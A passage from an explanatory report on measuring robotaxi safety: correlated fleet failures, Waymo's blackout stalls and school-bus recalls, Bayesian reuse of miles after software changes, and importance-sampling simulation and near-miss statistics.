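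A fleet with 40 independent crashes in 40 million miles has a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.4 crashes per million miles. Suppose instead that all 40 happened on four days, and that on each day a single fault made ten cars crash. The interval must then be based on the four bad days, because the crashes within each day were not independent. A count of four has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 10.2 bad days, which is 11 to 102 crashes, or 0.3 to 2.6 per million miles. Four independent crashes in 4 million miles would give the same interval. In general, if crashes come in groups of m, the interval is about √m times as wide as it would be if they were independent.

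Clustering of this kind would not overturn Waymo's results so far. Even if all of its roughly 183 injury crashes had come in groups of ten, the interval around its 82% reduction would widen only from 79–85% to about 72–89%. A shared failure that has not yet happened is a greater concern, because no adjustment to the existing crash data can account for it. If a citywide emergency triggers the failure, the number of such emergencies the fleet has been through is a better measure of its experience than its mileage.

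San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025 was one such emergency. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to go. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, leaving cars waiting in the road. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

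The fullest account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator. It gives Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stoppages longer than two minutes. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it apparently mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals.

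City records show that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. At a state conference in January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's count of three is probably incomplete, because its staff were dealing with the emergency instead of keeping records about robotaxis.

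By the end of September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million rider-only miles, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Almost all of that driving took place when few cars needed help at the same time, so the crash record was not evidence of how the remote staff would cope with a surge. There had been a warning elsewhere. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

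Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can fix a problem across a whole fleet if the update works. Waymo could send one to all its cars after the power cut, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver in a city.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

Waymo's repair for school buses apparently did not fully work. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo had updated its cars by 17 November and said it believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December,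 after the update was in place. The NTSB gives the number of vehicles as 3,067, while NHTSA later put the number updated at 2,895.

More violations followed, including one described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

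To judge whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than people do, we would need to know how many stopped buses each group meets. Nobody has published those figures, so outsiders cannot check Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Those incidents show that the problem continued, but they do not prove that the update had no effect, since the fleet was growing and people were watching for violations.

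The mileage record before September 2025 showed no sign of this fault. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, the expected number of injuries from the 20 violations in Austin would be 0.02. *Driving the long tail*, by the driving-system developer Mobileye, notes that a failure can be rare across all driving and still happen repeatedly in variations of the same scene. A child who boards a bus on a busy robotaxi route faces that failure far more often than the fleet-wide average suggests.

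Later recalls also covered dangerous behavior that rarely caused injuries. According to NHTSA's notice of the May 2026 recall that followed the San Antonio flood, cars on faster roads might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June after several cars drove past ramp-closure signs into the zones.

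On 19 November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to filings described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury. The incidents happened months after the construction-zone recall, so the changes Waymo made in June had not kept its cars out of every closed part of a freeway.

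The other recall followed a collision on 8 May. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Most human drivers would have remembered that the officer was still there. The crash count includes this collision but no information about the fault, which could affect every car in the fleet.

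The number of recalls does not by itself measure danger, because a company that reports faults promptly will have more recalls than one that does not report them. Every Waymo recall covers much or all of its fleet because the cars share their software.

### Do crash totals already include every kind of failure?

Waymo has replied to such concerns that its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduces injury-causing crashes, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is a good answer about the past, because an injury crash counts whether its cause was a common fault, a rare one or a mistake no person would make. If Koopman's two fleets both had half as many injury crashes as human drivers, both would have reduced injuries by half, though the second would be harder to improve.

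The reply is weaker for severe failures that are too rare to have happened yet. Waymo has recently been driving about 190 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would average about two deaths at the national rate RAND used. Suppose a fleet of the same size killed no one on ordinary days but had a shared fault that would kill 50 people in a disaster once a decade on average. It would average five deaths a year, more than twice the human number, but would still have about a 60% chance of going five years without a death.

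Crash totals also leave out some harm. If a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the death would not be counted as a robotaxi crash. The totals don't show who is harmed, either. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a fleet that kills fewer people than human drivers do, but whose victims are all children in crosswalks. Many people would still consider that fleet unacceptable, because it would have moved the danger onto children.

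Regulators can measure these failures against exposure other than miles. They could divide school-bus violations by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, and examine stoppages separately for each citywide emergency. At present they would depend on companies to supply the data. Waymo gave the state detailed reports on its stoppages during the power cut but claimed the reports were confidential, so San Francisco does not know how long the cars blocked its streets or where. The city has asked the state to reject that claim so the city can plan for an earthquake with a much larger fleet on the roads.

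## Which past miles still count after a software update or a move to a new city

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles come from many software releases in five metropolitan areas. They include no miles from the next release or from any city the company has yet to enter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that analysts often either keep all of an old record after a change or discard it. Keeping all of it can lead to overconfident claims, and discarding it wastes evidence that was expensive to collect. Statisticians can instead calculate partial credit for the old miles, but the amount depends on how sure engineers are that the change has not made the cars worse.

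### Pooling software versions

Waymo defends pooling miles from different releases by arguing that smaller groups of miles have less statistical power and that recent driving dominates the total. The loss of power is now less of a problem, at least for injuries. The fleet has recently driven about 16 million miles a month, and at its usual rate it would average 10.7 injury crashes over that distance. Suppose Waymo installs a new release on every car and treats 17 or more injury crashes in the next month as a warning. If the release is no worse than earlier ones, the chance of a false warning is just under 5%. If it doubles the injury-crash rate, the chance of a warning is 86%. But if it raises the rate by 25%, the chance is only 19%. A month is also far too short to judge serious injuries, since the whole record contains only three serious-injury crashes.

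The pooled figure would barely change in any of these cases. A month at double the usual crash rate would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 81%. Waymo says more mileage will let it study shorter periods.

Outsiders cannot separate crashes by software release. For a paper on insurance pricing, Jang collected federal reports of 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. The reports contained only three version labels, and one covered about 99% of the crashes. Waymo changed how its cars handle stopped school buses during that period, so the labels are too coarse to compare the cars before and after an update.

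### Combining miles with prior knowledge

Engineers know something about a release from its design and testing before it has driven any miles. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the driving record. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. This gives the probability that the rate is below a chosen limit, which RAND's classical method does not provide. The prior is difficult to choose because nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to every possible death rate. When there are few or no deaths to count, an arbitrary prior can determine the result.

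Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is below a target, instead of a full prior distribution. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao and colleagues worked out this worst case for driverless cars. Let ε be the target, θ the prior confidence that the cars meet it, and p the death rate they have to beat. If nobody has died, the worst prior contains only two possible rates. It gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the target. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above p. A much more dangerous fleet would probably have killed someone already, so the hardest one to rule out is only slightly over the limit. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the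 true rate is below p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues used RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for p and a target 100 times lower. For 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the formula gives these distances:

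| Prior confidence that the cars meet the target | Miles needed with no deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The classical calculation gives 275 million miles whatever the engineers believe. With 95% prior confidence, the Bayesian formula requires no driving at all.

In the 69-million-mile case, most of the confidence comes from the engineers' prior judgment rather than the driving record. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so the clean record is weak evidence. It is enough only because the engineers were already 90% confident and needed to reach 95%. More driving also cannot show that the cars are safer than the target rate, ε, because the engineers made no claim about lower rates and the worst-case prior therefore gives them no probability.

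### After a death

A single death makes a much larger difference to this calculation than to a classical one. In the worst case, cars that meet the target are so safe that they almost never have a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence that the fleet does not meet it. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest death rate the analyst considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per million billion miles, because even perfect software cannot prevent every tyre or engine failure. With that floor and 90% prior confidence, one death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. A floor of one death per 100 billion miles would raise it to about 710 million instead. It is hard to justify choosing one of these floors over the other.

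The clean-record figures therefore do not apply directly to Waymo, whose driverless cars have been in three fatal crashes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a company redesigns its software after a fatal crash, the data on that death could become obsolete. By the same reasoning, the miles the old software drove without a death would also lose some of their value as evidence.

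### What could justify the prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the track record of similar systems. If engineers verified many earlier systems in the same way, they can count how many later proved as safe as claimed. Driverless cars have no such record for a target of being 100 times safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, confirming that even one earlier system had met that target would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, and Waymo has driven about 1% of that distance.

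A simple backup system is a more promising source of confidence. Many driverless cars have a separate safety subsystem that can bring the car to a stop. Engineers may be able to build it without machine learning and check it with conventional methods. If it handles most failures of the main software, it might also keep the overall death rate fairly steady as that software changes, which would be a reason to keep counting old miles. But an update also changes the situations the backup has to handle. Stopping can also be dangerous. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while it was pulling over.

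Simulation without failures can also strengthen confidence, provided it represents real driving well. But 90% confidence can leave more risk than it seems to. Strigini (2025) gives the example of engineers who are 90% confident that a system fails only once in 10 million missions. If they are wrong, it could fail once in 100. The overall chance of failure per mission is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the engineers are wrong.

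Strigini recommends looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were false. If engineers were 90% confident in the main claim, and could show that the system would fail at most once in 10,000 missions even if that claim were false, the overall chance of failure would drop to about 1 in 100,000 per mission. Raising their confidence in the main claim from 90% to 95% would reduce that chance far less.

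### Carrying miles across a change

To reuse miles from an old version, engineers also have to say how confident they are that the new version's death rate is no higher. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers were 90% confident at the start that it met the target. The table shows how far the new version must then drive without a death to reach the same 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The figures are calculated from their formula, though Zhao and colleagues give the last one as around 170 million.

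| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed with no deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

At 95%, the new version needs slightly more miles than the old one did, even with the old record taken into account, because the calculation assumes nothing about the new version except how it compares with the old one. Engineers who were directly 90% confident that the new version met the target could ignore the old miles and would need only 69 million new ones.

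More miles by the old version cannot make up for serious doubt about the change. At 80% confidence in the change, the new version would need at least 161 million miles of its own, however far the old one had driven. The old record could be enough by itself only if that confidence were above about 95.5%. The worst case is a nearly perfect old version followed by a new one that is slightly more dangerous than human drivers. A clean record for the old version cannot rule this out, because a nearly perfect version would produce such a record. Beyond a certain distance, more clean miles by the old version count against the new one, because they make it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect and that the new one has not matched it.

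A company would struggle to use past updates alone to justify 99% confidence that a new one hasn't made its cars worse. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 updates with no harmful ones among them to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are harmful. It would also have to recognise the harmful ones, and a single month's driving would usually be too little for Waymo to detect a 25% rise in injury crashes.

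The method works better for a move to easier conditions, because engineers can check whether the conditions are easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues imagine a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue through spring and summer. In their example, dangerous situations make up 14% of winter driving but 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A move from summer to winter would not have this support. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth as much as a summer one. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

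### Expanding in steps

A company can also limit the harm from misplaced confidence by deploying in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose starting with a small amount of driving and expanding gradually, with each step depending on the safety record of the one before. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable, because any claim of very high safety has a real chance of being wrong.

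As a simplified example of how the steps might work, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a fleet will practically never have a fatal crash, but cannot say how dangerous it is if they are wrong. If the fleet then drives for a period without a fatal crash, the highest possible chance of one in the next stage depends on how long that stage is compared with the driving so far.

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a fatal crash in it |
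| --- | --- |
| One-tenth of the miles driven so far | 0.4% |
| Equal to the miles driven so far | 2.6% |
| Twice the miles driven so far | 4.0% |
| Ten times the miles driven so far | 7.3% |

If a regulator accepted a risk of 2.6% per stage, the fleet could double its total mileage each time. Starting from 1 million miles, it would reach the 275 million in RAND's calculation after about eight doublings. The first stage has no earlier miles to support it, so its worst-case risk is the full 10%, which is a good reason to begin with few cars and close monitoring.

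Waymo's rider-only total slightly more than doubled in the nine months to June 2026, which would be about one stage in this scheme. But the calculation assumes that the fleet's death rate stays the same between stages. If the company changes the software or adds freeways as it expands, it also needs evidence that the change does not raise the death rate, and the earlier miles may justify only a much smaller expansion.

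### Coarse failure records

Whether old failures still matter may depend on what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered software that monitors a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can make the mistake of intervening unnecessarily or of allowing a dangerous movement. A coarse record shows how many mistakes the software has made but not which kind.

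The missing detail makes no difference until the first mistake, after which it can greatly change how much more evidence is needed. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. To restore 95% confidence, an analyst with the coarse record would ask for about 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who knew the kind of mistake would ask for about 10 trillion.

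The gap arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes. If the record shows that mistake, the analyst has to take seriously the possibility that the monitor is not a good one. If the evidence cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make it, no number of later successes can restore confidence. An analyst with only the coarse record never faces this problem, so the same cautious method leads to a more optimistic conclusion.

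These are extreme cases based on worst-case assumptions, so the factor of 1,000 does not estimate how wrong real safety claims are. The figures apply only between major updates, and they count software decisions, which Salako and Muhammad do not convert into miles or crashes. As a practical remedy, they recommend that analysts who do not know which kinds of failure occurred repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the least favourable result.

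Salako and Muhammad also dropped the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. As the number of correct decisions grew, confidence first rose and then fell. Even an unreliable monitor can go a long time without a mistake if conditions stay easy, so a very long run without mistakes may be stronger evidence of easy conditions than of reliable software.

They report that Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, found a similar problem with assessments that ignore a car's different modes of operation. The problem could arise, for example, when miles from different road types are combined. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the death rate after 100 million miles without a death is 3 per 100 million miles. If only 5 million of those miles were on freeways, the upper limit for freeway driving alone would be 60 per 100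 million.

### New cities and freeways

Waymo's injury-crash record has carried over fairly well between the five areas it reports on. If each city had matched the combined rate of the other four areas, Waymo would have had about 14 injury crashes in Austin and 6 in Atlanta over the miles it drove there. It had about 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. Los Angeles did worse, with 58 injury crashes instead of the expected 41. All five records cover surface streets in places with little snow, so this is a fairly easy test of whether a safety record carries over to a new city.

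Insurers need such predictions to set a price before a service opens. Jang's method is based on credibility theory, which insurers use to combine a city's record with the average for all cities. The more reliable the city's record, the more weight it receives. Phoenix's record received a weight of 46% and Austin's 12%, so the average still received more than half the weight, even for a city with tens of millions of miles. Jang counted reported crashes of any severity, which are far more common than insurance claims.

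Applying the average rate from other cities would also have greatly overestimated Phoenix's crashes. At the combined rate for San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Phoenix would have had about 345 reported crashes, but it had 134. Part of the gap may come from Jang's mileage estimates. Jang divided the miles among cities by their shares of all driving up to December 2025, which probably gives too few to Austin, where the service was newer and growing quickly. Austin's total mileage roughly doubled in the following six months, so its crash rate of 10.2 per million miles, the highest of the four, is probably too high.

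Jang also predicted crash rates for cities without a usable record by measuring how closely they resembled the four cities that had one. The model matched Boston and Miami most closely with San Francisco, and Denver with Austin.

| City | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miami | 0.7 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | 1.2 | 0.1 to 8.3 |
| Denver | 1.0 | 0.2 to 3.9 |

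The central predictions are too low to be useful. Waymo's lowest rate in the four cities was 2.9, and nothing suggests it would do several times better in Boston. The predictions are probably low because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version label that covers nearly all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including this effect would raise the predictions to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, in line with the rates in the other cities.

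Jang's measure of similarity, which matches Denver with Austin, uses roads, population, land use and past human crashes. The wider model includes rain and fog but not snow, so an insurer could not tell from it that Austin's record is weak evidence of safety in a Denver winter. Jang calculated that a study would need about twelve cities to have a good chance of showing that this measure predicts better than a simpler one. Waymo already operates in more cities than that, but it publishes mileage for only five areas.

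Freeways are a bigger change than most new cities, and Waymo's surface-street results may not carry over to them. Nearly half of the injury crashes its cars avoid are collisions between vehicles at intersections, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. Waymo reduced front-to-rear crashes much less, and these are a major danger on freeways. A car that stops because its software can't handle a situation is also in more danger when the traffic behind it is moving at freeway speed.

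For these reasons, engineers would struggle to justify 99% confidence that the cars are no worse on freeways. At 80% confidence, the calculation by Zhao and colleagues would require 177 million freeway miles without a death. The actual figure would be higher, because human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, and the cars would have to beat that lower rate.

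## Simulation, scenario tests and the decision to release

A company has to decide whether to let its cars onto freeways before they can drive 177 million miles there without a death. It must base that decision on other evidence, mostly from simulation, test tracks and studies of past crashes. In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and test software on it before release. To turn the results into a crash rate, they also need to know how often the situation arises on real roads and whether the simulated cars and people behave like real ones.

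### Making danger more frequent

A simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on trips where nothing dangerous happens. Importance sampling is a statistical method that makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test and then corrects the result. If P(x) is the probability of a trip x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, the trip gets a weight of

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

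To estimate the crash rate, the analyst adds up the weights of the trips that ended in a crash and divides by the total number of test trips, n:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(x), summed over the trips with a crash

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000. The automated car crashes in 1% of those cases and never crashes otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million trips. Measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or 96 million ordinary trips. Suppose engineers instead put a dangerous cut-in into half of the test trips. Cut-ins are then 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so the engineers count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 10,000 test trips the car would crash about 50 times, which counts as 0.01 crashes. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives the true rate of one crash per million. Reaching 96 crashes now takes only 19,200 trips.

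The best-known use of this method for driverless cars is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained simulated cars by trial and error to drive normally most of the time but occasionally make a hostile move, with a known probability, when it was most likely to cause a crash. More than 99% of the time steps were uneventful and gave no information about crashes, so the researchers deleted them and trained the cars on the rest.

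On a simulated two-lane highway, the hostile traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, and the weights corrected the estimate to agree with ordinary simulation. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests of 400 metres each, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each without the method. They therefore claimed that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The comparison is with ordinary simulation, so it shows that the method is efficient but not that the simulated traffic is realistic. The tests varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather.

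Several of the same researchers have since built the method into a driving test that outsiders could run without access to a company's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and then whole trips through simulated traffic with importance sampling. *Part II* (2026) reports the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of tests in which someone crossed outside a crosswalk, and it collided in 71% of those in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. On whole trips it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

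These results do not apply to commercial robotaxis, because Autoware is mainly a research system. They are also an easy test of importance sampling, because crashes were frequent. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles. The examination did help find faults. Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

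### From near misses to crashes

Engineers can also learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. One measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stopped truck, has a time to collision of two seconds. Another measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another reaching it, such as the 0.8 seconds between a cyclist clearing a car's path and the car getting there.

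A count of near misses predicts crashes only if the two have a stable relationship. Time to collision is calculated as if both road users will keep their current speeds, so it is the same for a driver about to brake and one looking at a phone. Software that reacts faster than people might have just as many near misses but fewer crashes. Some dangers, such as driving into floodwater, produce no near miss with another road user.

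Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, offers a way to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. The analyst chooses a threshold, such as a post-encroachment time of one second, and records how far each near miss falls below it. If the gap was 0.8 seconds, the shortfall y is 0.2. At a shortfall of one second there is no gap left, and the road users collide. For a sufficiently extreme threshold, shortfalls often follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a shortfall exceeds y is

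(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the shortfalls and ξ sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses below one second in a million miles, and σ is 0.15 seconds. The predicted number of crashes depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Predicted crashes per million miles |
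| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1 in 59,000 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 in 790 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 165 | 0.6 |

A hundred near misses are too few to tell these values of ξ apart reliably, although the highest prediction is more than 300 times the lowest. If ξ were −0.15, the formula would give crashes a probability of zero. The method is more trustworthy for common types of conflict, where engineers can collect thousands of near misses and compare the prediction with actual crashes. It can give an early warning about a new release, but its predictions are weak evidence that deaths will be rare.

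### Reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver

Waymo has tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company's researchers collected every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and excluded those in conditions where its cars did not operate. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes* reported that 72 crashes remained. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, reconstructed each one and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. In two-vehicle crashes they usually replaced each driver in turn, which brought the total to 91 simulations.

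In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. In the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of these crashes, or 82%, and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers began with cases in which a human driver had already failed, so almost any competent replacement would look better. The software needed no urgent manoeuvre to avoid starting the crashes. It mostly drove steadily and obeyed the rules, as many sober, careful people would have done. The sample also contains no crash of a kind that only software would start, and could not include anything like the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

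The responding role is a harder test, for which Waymo built a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Waymo's *Collision avoidance effectiveness* compared this model with the company's software in simulations of the Chandler crashes, leaving out those in which another vehicle hit the responding car from behind. In the 16 conflicts the software entered, it avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. Waymo also estimated that its software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

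No real person is always attentive, so this is a demanding benchmark. But a difference of two collisions in 16 conflicts is small, and another set of crashes could easily reverse it. The comparison also covers only the response to a conflict. The model starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from any cautious driving beforehand. Waymo ran both studies on its own software, and an outsider would need that software to repeat them.

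Regulators have adopted a similar idea. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, require a system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The rules provide two mathematical models of such a driver for deciding which collisions a system should have prevented. The result depends partly on the model, because more collisions count as unavoidable if the modelled driver reacts more slowly.

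### How a simulation can mislead

In the importance-sampling example, the estimated crash rate is proportional to the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins. If they happen on one trip in 2,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true rate is five times the estimate. More simulation would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that the difference between two systems' crash rates depends on the same frequencies. A system that handles cut-ins well and pedestrians badly may therefore rank first or last depending on the assumed traffic. The paper proposes measuring what share of the range of possible situations is dangerous, regardless of how often they occur. This avoids having to assume frequencies, but it gives everyday situations the same weight as those that happen once in a century.

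The test can also miss faults outside the chosen dangers. Suppose the same car has a hidden fault that causes one crash per million ordinary trips, which brings its true rate to about two crashes per million trips. A test of 10,000 trips contains only 5,000 ordinary ones, and there is a 99.5% chance that none of them would reveal the fault. The estimate would then be about half the true rate. Statisticians still call the method unbiased, because the average over many tests would be right. In the rare test where the fault did appear, the estimate would be about 200 crashes per million, which would make up for the low estimates in the others. But a company that runs the test once doesn't get the benefit of that average. The average is also right only if every situation that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test, and a flood has no chance of appearing if nobody has put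 it into the simulator.

In the skills examination, Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a car that passes one version of a situation will probably pass slightly different versions too. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure at zero for situations close to a passed test. The confidence they report depends on that assumption, which may not hold for software based on neural networks, because such software can fail in one case and succeed in another that looks almost the same.

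Judging whether a simulator is realistic is also hard. In the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is partly a result of the researchers adjusting how often simulated drivers make mistakes so that the crashes would resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies unrealistic behaviour, unrealistic motion and the wrong mix of crash types as common faults in simulated crashes. He, Fan and colleagues warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) that such gaps can make a system look safer than it is. Their co-authors include Feng and Liu, who are among the leading developers of accelerated simulation.

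Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a formal check of a simulator's realism in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The simulator reaches only 83%, and running twice as many simulations raises this only to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 simulations and passes. A further 50,000 simulations give a rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%.

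That narrow interval applies only to the simulator, and the 500 real situations are compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5.0% on the road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check works poorly for rare failures. If a car crashes once in a million situations, a few hundred real ones will almost certainly contain no crash, so a simulator that wrongly makes crashes impossible will appear to match them. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physics and how well its developers built it.

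They also question whether testing chosen scenarios always improves safety more than testing on ordinary miles. Suppose a company divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of situation. If one rare kind makes up 1 in 10,000 real situations and the car fails in 10% of those cases, 100 tests of it will almost certainly expose the fault. Ten thousand randomly chosen situations would expose it only about 10% of the time. But if the car instead fails once in 1,000 times in a kind of situation that makes up half of all driving, random testing would find the fault 99% of the time, and the equal division only about 10% of the time. Companies therefore need both kinds of test. Because the common fault causes 50 times as many failures on the road as the rare one, the number of faults a company has fixed is a poor measure of how much safer its cars have become.

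### Joining the evidence in a safety case

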